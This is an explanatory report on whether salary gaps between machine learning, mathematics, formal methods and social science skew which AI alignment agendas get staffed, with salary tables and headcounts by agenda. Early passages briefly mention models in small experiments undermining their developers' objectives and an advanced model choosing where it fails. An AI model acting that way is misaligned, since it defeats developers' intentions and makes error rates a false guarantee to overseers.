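# How pay gaps between disciplines affect which alignment research gets staffed

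## What does it mean for pay to steer alignment research?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It draws on machine learning engineers, who build and train AI models, as well as mathematicians, specialists in formal proof, and social scientists. Market pay differs several-fold between these disciplines, and machine learning engineers earn the most.

A funder with a fixed budget can therefore hire more mathematicians or social scientists than machine learning engineers. Yet engineers appear to do most of the work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, roughly estimates that hundreds of people adjust and examine trained models, while ten or fewer work on each theoretical agenda for which it has a figure. Arb counted people by agenda, not by training, so the dominance of engineers is an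 inference from the kind of work people do. Engineers may dominate because engineering is the most useful kind of alignment research, or because pay differences have pushed people and money towards some research and away from the rest.

Alignment is a problem because developers build a modern AI model by training a large neural network on data and rewarding the outputs they like, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour, so they have to find out afterwards how it behaves. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes the field as work on AI that does what people intend, without harmful side effects, and that people can still oversee and control. UK AISI expects today's training methods to fall short for more capable systems, and points to small experiments in which models showed signs of undermining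 their developers' intended objectives.

### Which agendas need which disciplines

An alignment agenda is a research programme with its own idea of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Agendas involve different kinds of work, so they suit people with different skills. UK AISI arranged its funding priorities by academic discipline in *Our priority research areas*, which sets out questions for each field, running roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

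Interpretability, evaluations and post-training all need machine learning engineering, because the work requires running, modifying and debugging large models. Interpretability researchers look for components inside a trained network, work out what each one computes, then alter a component and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. Evaluation teams build and run tests of what a model can do or tends to do, often by having it work through a long software task on its own. Post-training means adjusting a model after its initial training, for instance so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

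Engineering experience matters most where research turns into a product. MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety careers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have a separate track of staff who put safety methods into production. These staff have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, getting facts right or following instructions. The job requires senior software engineers with years in industry, and nobody can study it from outside a lab.

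Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and rational choice are. Its researchers write definitions and prove theorems, which doesn't require a large model. Learning theory, which uses mathematics to study when a system that has learned from examples will do well on new ones, is closer to practice. According to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a model can score well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting, for example because the inputs have shifted or an adversary has supplied the worst possible prompt.

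Alignment also changes which mathematics is needed. Ordinary learning theory allows a system to fail on some small fraction ε of cases and treats those cases as randomly scattered. UK AISI's alignment team points out in its research agenda that a sufficiently advanced model could choose where it fails. An error rate of one in a million is much less reassuring if the model chooses when to fail than if the errors are random. The institute wants proofs that a safety process would work in the limit, given enough resources, and it looks to complexity theory and game theory as well as learning theory for those proofs.

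Formal methods are techniques for specifying a system mathematically and producing a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification. The guaranteed-safe AI agenda applies them to what AI systems produce. For example, an AI might write the control software for a power grid and supply a proof that the grid stays within stated limits, given a mathematical model of how the grid behaves. Ammann (2026) directs one such programme at the British research agency ARIA. Her thesis for it, *Safeguarded AI*, proposes a common modelling language built on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, together with proof certificates that are hard to find but easy to check, so that AI systems can do the searching. Building such tools requires knowledge of logic and programming languages more than skill at training neural networks.

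Alignment research needs social scientists when the evidence is about people. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their answers, and the judges have limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, as UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda notes. Measuring the resulting errors, and finding ways of working that reduce them, requires experiments on human subjects. Other agendas cover whose values a model should follow when people disagree, or which institutions should govern it, and these questions draw on law, economics and political theory. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses a method from statistical physics to predict when misalignment emerges in groups of AI agents that influence one another, and concludes that preventing it would also take sociology, psychology and the study of institutions.

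Research agendas match disciplines only loosely, and many people work across disciplines. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, have a grant from UK AISI to apply mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, is working with Surya Ganguli on the algorithms that adjust a model during training. David Dalrymple (davidad), who launched ARIA's mathematical programme, is a software engineer who once worked at Twitter. In one strand of her thesis for the same programme, Ammann wants social choice theory and psychology applied to the question of whose tolerance for risk a specification should express. At the workshop behind *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026), on AI that works alongside people, participants were split about evenly between machine learning and the social sciences.

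People with skills from more than one discipline complicate any argument about pay. A person's outside offer, the best pay she could get outside alignment, depends on all her skills, not the name of her degree. A mathematician who has learned to train large models gets a machine learning engineer's offers.

### Employers and funders

Four kinds of employer hire alignment researchers. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay alignment staff out of investment and revenue, and want many of the same skills for their products. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR rely mostly on grants. Universities employ professors and doctoral students on academic pay scales. Government institutes are the newest kind. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

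Job adverts from different kinds of employer differ as one would expect. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety and security adverts on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Software engineering was among the main skills in 39 per cent of adverts from labs and 33 per cent of those from UK AISI, but only about 12 per cent of those from other public institutions. Universities asked for research skills in 86 per cent of their adverts, while nonprofits asked for research skills in 47 per cent and policy skills in 30 per cent. The adverts include policy and security jobs as well as alignment research, and more than half came from organisations not sorted into any of the four categories. They indicate what each kind of employer looks for, but not reliably how many people it employs.

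Much of the money outside the labs comes from a few funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a philanthropic funder financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It is by far the largest funder in AI safety, with about $400 million of grants in 2025 according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). UK AISI is a funder as well as an employer. It runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, and the project awarded over £27 million in its first round. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body for ambitious research, pays for formal methods through its £59 million programme *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

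### Two gaps that pull differently

The discipline pay gap is the difference between what people in two disciplines earn at a similar level of seniority. It affects how many people from each discipline a budget can hire. The pay cut is what a person could earn elsewhere minus what the alignment job pays, and it affects whether they accept the job. It can be negative. For example, a sociologist who could earn $70,000 elsewhere and takes an alignment job at $90,000 has a pay cut of minus $20,000.

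These two quantities are easy to confuse, and they can support opposite conclusions. In an example with invented figures, a nonprofit with $1.2 million a year for salaries is choosing between engineers and mathematicians.

| | Engineer | Mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Outside offer | $420,000 | $200,000 |
| Pay at the nonprofit | $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Pay cut | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| People the budget buys | 3 | 10 |

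The nonprofit can hire ten mathematicians for the price of three engineers, so the pay gap between disciplines strongly favours hiring mathematicians. But an engineer who joins gives up about 5 per cent of what she could earn, while a mathematician gives up 40 per cent. The nonprofit may therefore find that its engineering posts fill while its cheaper mathematics posts stay empty, and anyone who saw only the staff list would think it preferred engineering.

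The nonprofit could also offer mathematicians $190,000. Their pay cut would fall to 5 per cent, and the budget would still cover six of them, compared with three engineers. The market largely sets what a discipline costs, but an employer has some control over the pay cut it asks people to take. If mathematicians turn down $120,000, some may still be available at a higher salary.

### Skew

From here on, "skew" means staffing that differs from what the same funders and researchers would choose on the merits if all disciplines cost the same. If nine in ten alignment researchers were engineers, there would be no skew as long as those funders and researchers would have wanted the same share at equal prices. The definition also takes people's beliefs as given, so if a funder neglects agent foundations because she thinks it will never work, that isn't skew, even if she is wrong.

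Pay gaps can also skew research away from the more expensive discipline. If engineers cost no more than sociologists, funders might hire even more of them, in which case today's engineer-heavy field has too little engineering by its own standards. We would expect this effect from engineers' higher pay alone. An argument that pay skews the field *towards* engineering needs another mechanism, such as smaller pay cuts in engineering jobs or students choosing their training partly for the salary.

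Nobody can observe skew directly, because nobody can observe what the field would look like if all disciplines were paid equally. Comparing well-paid disciplines with badly paid ones does not solve this. Companies pay a great deal for machine learning skills because those skills are useful for work on frontier models, and alignment teams may want them for the same reason, so high pay and usefulness to alignment tend to go together. Asking researchers which agendas are promising is better but still imperfect, because they form their views inside the field as it now stands. If past pay shaped that field, it has probably shaped their views too.

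The remaining evidence, including what funders say they want, is indirect. When it launched its fund, UK AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately focused on areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". At least one large funder therefore thinks the balance of the field is off, but underrating an area means misjudging its merit, and the statement gives no reason to think pay caused this. By contrast, the employers MATS Research interviewed most wanted people who can quickly run experiments on established agendas, although many expected to value founders of new research directions more within two years.

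Pay could also steer research through people's career choices. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, observes that most organisers of university AI safety groups hope to become researchers rather than managers or field-builders. It suggests this is because they usually study computer science and because technical jobs tend to pay better. High pay could draw people towards engineering in the same way, but the review compares technical jobs with generalist ones and doesn't separate the effect of pay from that of field of study. It is therefore weak evidence about mathematicians or social scientists.

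Changes over time are more informative if their causes are known. ARIA had set aside £18 million for fine-tuning machine learning models, then moved it to mathematical tools. Ammann's explanation is that frontier models had improved faster than the agency expected, so specialised models no longer seemed the best use of the money. That reason has nothing to do with wages, although a funder trying to save on wages would be expected to make the same change. Causes are also hard to identify in open calls for research. The first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and the 60 winners include economists and cognitive scientists. They may have needed the money to work on alignment, or an invitation alone may have been enough.

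Any argument that pay skews alignment research also has to show that pay explains the skew better than other factors do. One such factor is what the field counts as proper research. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that AI safety has yet to accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation. Another is who knows whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that the literatures on AI safety and AI ethics barely mix, with 83 per cent homophily, the tendency of researchers to connect with others like themselves. MATS Research puts most weight on supervision, because a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors, even when funding is available.

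A pay rise would have different effects under each of these explanations. If mathematicians stay away because of the pay cut, better offers should bring them in. If employers do not see human studies as part of alignment research, they will not advertise posts for social scientists at any salary. And if an agenda has only two or three people able to supervise newcomers, higher pay will attract more applicants but will not enlarge the team much unless it also attracts people senior enough to supervise.

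## How much do the four disciplines earn?

Among new PhDs who join companies in the United States, computer scientists expect about 1.2 times the salary of mathematicians and about 1.4 times that of social scientists. Several-fold differences appear at frontier labs, where a typical researcher receives around a million dollars a year in total compensation (salary, bonus and the yearly value of company shares).

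### Salaries by degree

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, runs two surveys of people with doctorates. Its *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector* covers people who finished in 2024 and already had a definite job or postdoc (a temporary research post for recent PhDs). Its *Median annual salary of U.S. residing full-time employed doctoral scientists and engineers* covers people at every career stage who worked full time in 2023. Both surveys count basic salary, without bonuses or shares.

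The table compares pay in the four disciplines with pay at frontier labs. The lab salaries come from two 2026 Anthropic job adverts, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research*. The figure for star researchers is a rough estimate of total compensation from *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. All other figures are median US salaries.

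| Discipline | Postdoc (new PhDs, 2024) | Other academic job (new PhDs, 2024) | University (all career stages, 2023) | Company (new PhDs, 2024) | Company (all career stages, 2023) | Frontier lab (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (computer science degrees) | $70,000 | $100,000 | $119,000 | $180,000 | $212,000 | $350,000–500,000 salary for an experienced researcher in San Francisco; over $30 million total compensation for a few stars |
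| Mathematics and statistics | $70,000 | $68,000 | $99,000 | $150,000 | $189,000 | As above, for those with machine learning skills |
| Formal methods (range between the two rows above) | $70,000 | $68,000–100,000 | $99,000–119,000 | $150,000–180,000 | $189,000–212,000 | As above, for those with machine learning skills |
| Social sciences | $65,000 | $75,000 | $102,000 | $129,000 | $175,000 | $300,000–405,000 salary for an economist with a PhD in San Francisco |

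NCSES has no separate category for machine learning. Its computer science figures include people who work on databases or networks, so they probably understate what machine learning pays.

Postdoc pay hardly varies by discipline. Pay differs more in other jobs, and mathematicians gain the most by leaving academia. A new mathematics PhD expects to earn 2.2 times as much at a company as at a university, compared with 1.8 times for a computer scientist and 1.7 times for a social scientist. NCSES points out that mathematics is also the only broad field in which new PhDs expect to earn less in other academic jobs than in postdocs.

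An alignment employer that paid academic salaries would be asking a new mathematician to give up 55 per cent of a typical company salary, a computer scientist 44 per cent, and a social scientist 42 per cent.

The pay gap between disciplines in companies is smaller when people at all career stages are included. Mathematicians and social scientists who stay in companies may move into better-paid work over time, or companies may have raised pay offers to new computer scientists in particular. The two surveys can't distinguish these explanations.

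Salaries vary widely among social scientists. Among people with doctorates who worked in companies in 2023, the median was $204,000 for economists, $174,000 for political scientists and $154,000 for sociologists. The median for economists was so close to that for computer scientists that sampling error could explain the difference, and in universities economists earned more, $130,000 against $119,000. NCSES counts psychologists separately, and their company median was $140,000. Employers who need economists for alignment research, such as work on mechanism design, must therefore offer salaries close to a computer scientist's. Psychologists, who could run experiments on human judges, earn about a third less than economists.

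The gap is wider still for philosophers, whom these statistics count under the humanities. According to NCSES's *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*, new humanities PhDs in 2024 expected $74,000 from companies and $60,000 from academic jobs. New computer science PhDs joining companies expected 2.4 times as much as humanities PhDs joining companies.

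Salary depends at least as much on the kind of work as on the discipline. NCSES also sorted the 2023 salaries by main activity. Mathematics PhDs who mostly worked on computer applications had a median of $162,000, while those who mostly taught had a median of $84,000. For computer scientists, the medians were $200,000 and $100,000. Computer applications therefore paid about twice as much as teaching in both disciplines, but computer scientists in computer applications earned less than a quarter more than mathematicians doing the same kind of work. In research and development, the closest match to alignment work, computer scientists earned $189,000, mathematicians $150,000 and social scientists $135,000.

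### Professors

Tenure-track jobs in computing pay considerably more than the $100,000 that new computer scientists expect from academia as a whole. The Computing Research Association (CRA) runs the annual Taulbee survey of North American computing departments. According to CRA's *Faculty Salaries*, the median salary in US departments in 2025 was about $131,000 for assistant professors and $204,000 for full professors. Newly hired assistant professors received $128,000, new teaching professors $103,000 and new postdocs $63,000. The $100,000 figure, from NCSES, is lower probably because it mixes tenure-track jobs with teaching jobs and other university posts.

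CRA's salaries also cover only nine months. A new assistant professor whose grants paid her at the same monthly rate for the other three would earn about $171,000, close to the $180,000 that new computer scientists expect from companies. CRA works from the average salary in each department, so its figures don't show when an individual professor's pay is exceptional.

The equivalent survey for mathematicians, the American Mathematical Society's *Annual Survey of the Mathematical Sciences in the US* (2018), reports median salaries of $82,500 for assistant professors and $116,900 for full professors in one group of mathematics departments in 2017–18. These are far below the computing salaries, but the computing figures include eight more years of wage growth. The NCSES medians are a fairer comparison because they cover a single year, and they show computer scientists in universities earning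 about 20 per cent more than mathematicians.

### Formal methods and the best-paid mathematicians

People who work in formal methods usually have doctorates in computer science or mathematics, so the table gives them the range between the two. That range is only a rough guide, since a rare skill can be worth more than either degree would suggest. Their employers include Amazon's automated reasoning group, the research contractor Galois, and companies building AI systems that write proofs. Pay in those companies' job adverts would be a better measure of a specialist's outside offer.

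The medians are also a poor guide to what the best-paid mathematicians earn. Quantitative trading firms and AI companies both hire mathematicians, but NCSES puts these employers in the same category as insurers and drug makers. A small group could be earning several times the $189,000 median.

Anthropic's alignment advert shows how much machine learning skills can change a mathematician's prospects. The job requires a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience, along with significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering. Interviews are in Python, so a mathematician who has spent her career proving theorems on paper would probably fail. One who meets the requirements is eligible for a salary of at least $350,000, nearly twice the company median for her degree.

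### Why a few researchers earn millions

Epoch AI estimates that annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for AI postdocs to over $30 million for superstar researchers at frontier labs, a ratio of about 600. Most of the superstars' colleagues earn around $1 million, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI argues that even a small difference in research ability between the stars and their peers could produce most of the pay gap, through what economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. The effect requires that one person's work reach a large market and that hiring more people be a poor substitute for hiring a better one. Epoch AI finds a pattern of this kind across occupations in US wage data. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times what the median actor earns, while for truck drivers, who serve one customer at a time, the ratio is 1.4.

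Frontier labs meet both conditions. A lab serves all its users with a few models, so one researcher's improvement can reach close to a billion people. Computing power also limits how many large experiments a lab can run, so two good researchers can't easily replace one excellent one.

Epoch AI illustrates the second condition with a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets useful insights from three of the ten, and a very good researcher gets them from two. Hiring a second very good researcher adds little, because she finds much the same two insights. Only the star finds the third, and an insight that improves a product for a billion people can justify an enormous salary.

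Competition raises pay further. Labs believe they are racing for a very large prize, so even a slight advantage may be worth a lot to them. Meta allegedly offered packages of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI. Top researchers also know the results of experiments that a rival would have to pay to repeat, and many of them manage teams. Epoch AI concedes that it has no good way to quantify researcher quality, so nobody can say how much of the gap each cause explains.

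Neither condition is specific to machine learning, so the argument could also apply to the other disciplines. A philosopher who helps decide how a model treats people also affects every user, and ten mediocre philosophers may not replace a good one. But there don't appear to be several rich companies that each believe hiring a philosopher will help them beat their competitors. If labs came to believe that about theorists or social scientists, Rosen's theory would predict much higher pay for the best of them too.

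For most alignment hiring, the million-dollar figure matters more than the offers made to stars, because many experienced engineers could plausibly earn it, while very few people get offers like the stars'.

### Pay within one lab

Anthropic and OpenAI publish salary ranges in their job adverts. Comparing posts at the same lab, nearly all of which are in San Francisco, makes it much less likely that a pay gap between employers or cities is mistaken for one between disciplines.

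The Anthropic jobs compared here are the alignment researcher and economist from the table above, an interpretability researcher advertised separately, and two policy jobs. One policy job is for an analyst at the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic set up to study how its systems affect society, and the other is *Public Policy, Strategic Advisory*. At OpenAI, the technical job is *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, which involves applying alignment and interpretability methods to the company's models, and the social science job is *Economist*. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) gives the pay range for another OpenAI job, in biological and chemical risks.

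| Lab | Post | Salary range, without shares | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability researcher | $315,000–560,000 | $437,500 |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | $350,000–500,000 | $425,000 |
| Anthropic | Research economist | $300,000–405,000 | $352,500 |
| Anthropic | Analyst, Anthropic Institute | $295,000–345,000 | $320,000 |
| Anthropic | Public policy adviser (San Francisco or Washington) | $265,000–295,000 | $280,000 |
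| OpenAI | Safety researcher | $295,000–445,000 | $370,000 |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical risk researcher | $295,000–445,000 | $370,000 |
| OpenAI | Economist | $266,000–385,000 | $325,500 |

At the midpoints of their pay ranges, Anthropic's alignment researchers earn 1.2 times as much as its economists, 1.3 times as much as the Institute's analysts and 1.5 times as much as the policy advisers. OpenAI's safety researchers earn 1.1 times as much as its economists. The gaps are wider at the top of the ranges than at the bottom. Anthropic's range for alignment researchers starts $50,000 above its range for economists and ends $95,000 above it.

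These ratios may understate the gap between people of equal seniority. The Institute wants analysts with at least seven years of experience, and Anthropic prefers policy advisers with eight but sets no minimum in its alignment advert. OpenAI's experience requirements are more similar. Its safety researchers need at least four years of research engineering, and its economists need three to five years of work and a doctorate.

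Neither economist would do alignment research. Both jobs are about how AI affects growth, employment and wages, so the adverts show what labs will pay for a social scientist's skills, but not that the labs want those skills for alignment.

The biology post suggests that OpenAI may pay by the job rather than by the discipline. Outside the labs, new PhDs in biology expect $120,000 from companies and new computer scientists expect $180,000. But according to Axios, OpenAI offers its biological and chemical risk researcher the same range as a safety researcher. This is only one post, and OpenAI may want a biologist who can also do machine learning, who would have a higher outside offer than most biologists.

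Philosophers' pay at the labs is harder to estimate. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) names several of these philosophers, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that philosophy graduates are offered six-figure salaries, which could mean anything from a third of an alignment researcher's minimum salary to well above it.

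Job titles make the comparison harder. Anthropic lists its *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* job under AI research and engineering, but the work is training models to show better moral reasoning, honesty and good character, which are subjects philosophers study. OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* job is in the company's safety division, on a team that works on ways for the public to influence a model's values and on the effects of treating AI as human. A philosopher or psychologist in either job might well be on a technical researcher's salary. One OpenAI advert lists organisational and quantitative psychology among its preferred degrees, but the job involves research with data about employees.

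### Why these figures can mislead

Job adverts leave out shares, which seem to make up a large part of pay at the labs. If a typical researcher receives about a million dollars and her salary is at most $445,000, more than half of her pay comes from shares and bonuses. The pay gap between disciplines therefore also depends on how much each receives in shares. In an invented example, if Anthropic gave an alignment researcher $500,000 a year in shares and an economist $150,000, the ratio of the researcher's pay to the economist's would rise from 1.2 to 1.8 at the midpoint salaries. If both received shares in proportion to salary, the ratio would stay at 1.2.

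The million-dollar figure is uncertain, and Epoch AI describes its numbers as ballpark estimates. It relied on Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, for ordinary lab researchers and on news reports for stars. People who report their pay may not be typical of their colleagues, and the value of shares depends on the share price used.

Averages across all jobs also exaggerate the pay gap, because much of it reflects where people work. Excluding postdocs, new computer scientists expected a median salary of $156,000 in 2024 and new social scientists expected $85,000, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was 1.4 among those joining companies and 1.3 among those taking academic jobs. The overall ratio is higher because the computer scientists' overall median is close to their company salary, while the social scientists' is close to their academic one.

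People also choose whether to stay in academia, so academic salaries are a poor estimate of what professors could earn elsewhere. A computer science professor may have turned down a million dollars from a lab or may never have had an offer from a company, and we can't tell which from her university salary. Company salaries are no better an estimate, because the people who left may have had the best offers.

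The pay gap also depends on who counts as a mathematician. People with mathematics or statistics doctorates who work in companies had a median salary of $189,000 in 2023. NCSES, sorting people by occupation instead, put the median for mathematical scientists with doctorates, in all sectors, at $136,000, compared with $176,000 for computer and information scientists. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which includes people without doctorates, gives $121,680 for mathematicians and $103,300 for statisticians in May 2024. The ratio of a lab salary to the $103,300 figure is nearly twice its ratio to the $189,000 figure.

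Location also distorts the comparison, because NCSES's medians cover the whole country and the labs' technical jobs are mostly in San Francisco, where companies pay more in many occupations. Dividing a lab salary by a national median therefore overstates the difference between disciplines. Location may matter less within Anthropic, which offers €215,000–255,000 for a policy job in Paris. At $1.15 to the euro, the midpoint would be about $270,000, close to the $280,000 for its American policy adviser.

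Advertised salary ranges also change quickly. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* offered $280,000–600,000. By January 2026 the range for the equivalent job was $315,000–340,000, and by March it was $350,000–500,000. The midpoint rose by almost $100,000 in about two months, which is more than the difference between an alignment researcher and an economist. With the January range, the economist's midpoint would have been higher. A wide range may cover several levels of seniority, so small differences between posts in the table deserve little weight.

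### The ratios

In companies, computer scientists earn 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as mathematicians and 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as social scientists. The lower figure in each range is for all career stages and the higher one is for new PhDs. In universities, computer scientists earn 1.2 to 1.5 times as much as mathematicians and 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as social scientists. The degree-based range for formal methods implies that computer scientists in companies earn 1.0 to 1.2 times as much as formal methods researchers.

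Pay differs between the individual social sciences. In companies, computer scientists earn about the same as economists, 1.4 times as much as sociologists and 1.5 to 1.9 times as much as psychologists. At the labs, midpoint salaries, excluding shares, are 1.1 to 1.2 times as high for technical safety researchers as for economists, and 1.3 to 1.5 times as high as for policy staff.

The ratios are much larger for engineers who could work at a frontier lab. Total compensation of a million dollars is about five times the median company salary of a mathematician and nearly six times that of a social scientist. These ratios are a poor measure of pay gaps between the disciplines in general, because they compare total compensation with salary, and people a lab has already selected with the median person in another discipline. But a nonprofit choosing between an engineer with a lab offer and a mathematician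 without one may still face a five-fold difference in outside offers.

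## How many people work on each alignment agenda?

Two headcounts of AI safety researchers came out in 2025, one by organisation and the other by agenda. In both, many times more people work on empirical alignment research, which means running experiments on trained models, than on theory or social science. Both counts are rough, and neither shows which disciplines the researchers trained in.

### Staff by organisation

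*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that 67 active technical organisations employed 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the equivalent in part-time work. It estimated another 500 FTEs at 49 non-technical organisations, which work on policy, governance and advocacy.

McAleese looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and then visited their websites himself. He judged the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and describes the resulting figure as an intuitive guess. He also gave each organisation a single category. Adding up the active technical organisations in each category gives these totals:

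| Category | FTEs | Largest organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly empirical | 190 | Google DeepMind, Apart Research (30 each) |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40) |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AISI (50) |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | David Krueger's university group (15) |
| Security | 21 | Palisade Research, Realm Labs (6 each) |
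| Control and monitoring of models | 15 | Redwood Research (10) |
| Groups of interacting AI systems | 11 | Vincent Conitzer's university group (8) |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 | PIBBSS, ACS (5 each) |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail Research (5) |
| Other theory | 4 | Alignment Research Center (4) |
| Value learning | 3 | Meaning Alignment Institute (3) |
| Provably safe AI | 1 | ARIA (1) |
| Other | 8 | Epoch AI (5) |

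The six clearly empirical categories, from interpretability to control and monitoring, have 369 FTEs between them. Agent foundations, other theory and provably safe AI together have 13, so the ratio is about 28 to 1. The interdisciplinary and value learning groups, which are the closest to social science, also have 13.

Including the mixed category would widen the gap, since McAleese describes most of its work as empirical. But that category also contains training programmes and shared offices, such as MATS Research and Constellation, where many staff support other people's research instead of doing their own.

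Social scientists may be more common in the non-technical organisations. McAleese's table for these, which omits his latest additions, lists 489 FTEs, including 223 in governance, 161 in research and 79 in advocacy. Most of these people work on what governments and companies should do about AI. A political scientist who drafts regulations at the European AI Office isn't studying whose values a model should follow, so the 489 FTEs are a poor guide to how many social scientists do alignment research.

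### Staff by agenda

Arb Research sorted papers and blog posts into agendas and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on most of them. The table shows a selection. Arb didn't record anyone's discipline, so the last column is inferred from what the work involves.

| Agenda | The work | FTEs | Main skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Training models towards better behaviour, mostly in labs' post-training teams | Over 500 | Machine learning engineering |
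| Reverse engineering | Working out which algorithms a trained network uses | 100–200 | Machine learning engineering, some mathematics |
| Capability evaluations | Testing what models can do | Over 100 | Machine learning engineering |
| Sparse coding | Splitting a network's internal activity into separate concepts | 50–100 | Machine learning engineering |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Proving that AI outputs meet a formal specification | 10–100 | Formal methods, mathematics |
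| Data quality | Improving the human judgements that models learn from | 20–50 | Machine learning engineering, psychology |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Modelling how AI systems compete and cooperate | 10 | Game theory, economics |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proving that a safety process works given enough resources | 5–10 | Complexity theory, learning theory |
| Aligning to the social contract | Deriving rules for AI from civic principles | 5–10 | Law, political philosophy, cognitive science |
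| Heuristic explanations | Explaining networks formally enough to predict rare, extreme outputs | 1–10 | Mathematics, theoretical computer science |
| Human inductive biases | Comparing how people and AI systems learn | 4 | Cognitive science, machine learning |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Building a mathematical theory of agents that covers humans and AI | 3 | Mathematics |

Adding up the rows would count many people more than once. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is listed under five of Arb's 14 interpretability agendas. The lowest estimates for those 14 agendas add up to 384 FTEs, about three times McAleese's figure for interpretability.

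Double counting can only make a total too high, however, so a low total is still informative. Arb's highest estimates for eight theoretical agendas add up to 73 FTEs, which is less than its lowest estimate for reverse engineering alone, 100. The 73 excludes agent foundations, for which Arb gives no figure, but adding McAleese's figure of 8 FTEs would only raise the total to 81.

Six further agendas concern groups of AI systems, the values of different communities, or the institutions around AI. The estimates for them add up to 40 to 65 FTEs, without adjusting for overlap. These agendas use ideas from economics, law and political theory, but several of the researchers Arb names, including Conitzer, are computer scientists. The number of social scientists is therefore probably well below 65.

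Arb's lists of publications suggest a smaller gap between theory and experiments. They contain about 200 entries for interpretability and 65 for theory, or about three to one. Theorists may publish more per person, particularly because Arb counts blog posts as well as papers. Many may also work on alignment part-time, in which case there would be more people in theory than the FTEs suggest. The lists are incomplete, so they are only a weak check on Arb's headcounts.

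The largest number in the table, over 500 for iterative alignment, depends on what counts as alignment research. Arb says the figure is right only "in some sense". Post-training staff do alignment work in a broad sense, but they also make products more useful. McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on safety, and his total for all technical organisations is only about 100 higher than Arb's figure for this one agenda. Excluding iterative alignment makes it easier to assess whether pay steers alignment research, because labs would need most of those staff even if they cared only about revenue.

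### Errors in the counts

Readers of McAleese's post disputed several of his numbers. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while McAleese had listed 10. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on relevant topics. Another reader believed Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. McAleese had also listed Apart Research twice, at 10 FTEs and at 40, and replaced both entries with one of 30.

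The Berkeley researcher pointed out that the count also omits several Chinese groups and many academics who work on AI safety without belonging to an organisation that describes itself that way. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years were higher than in his previous count, in 2022, as if he kept discovering people who had already been in the field. The reader argued that if this continued, the current total would be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations, but had also changed how he estimated past years.

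An undercount doesn't matter much here if it affects every agenda equally. Uneven errors are more serious, and McAleese introduces several by assigning each organization to a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although Arb lists 13 safety teams there, on subjects from oversight to model welfare. Without Anthropic, interpretability would have 82 FTEs, fewer than evaluations. But most of Anthropic's other safety teams also do empirical work, so moving their staff to other categories would hardly change the balance between experiments and theory.

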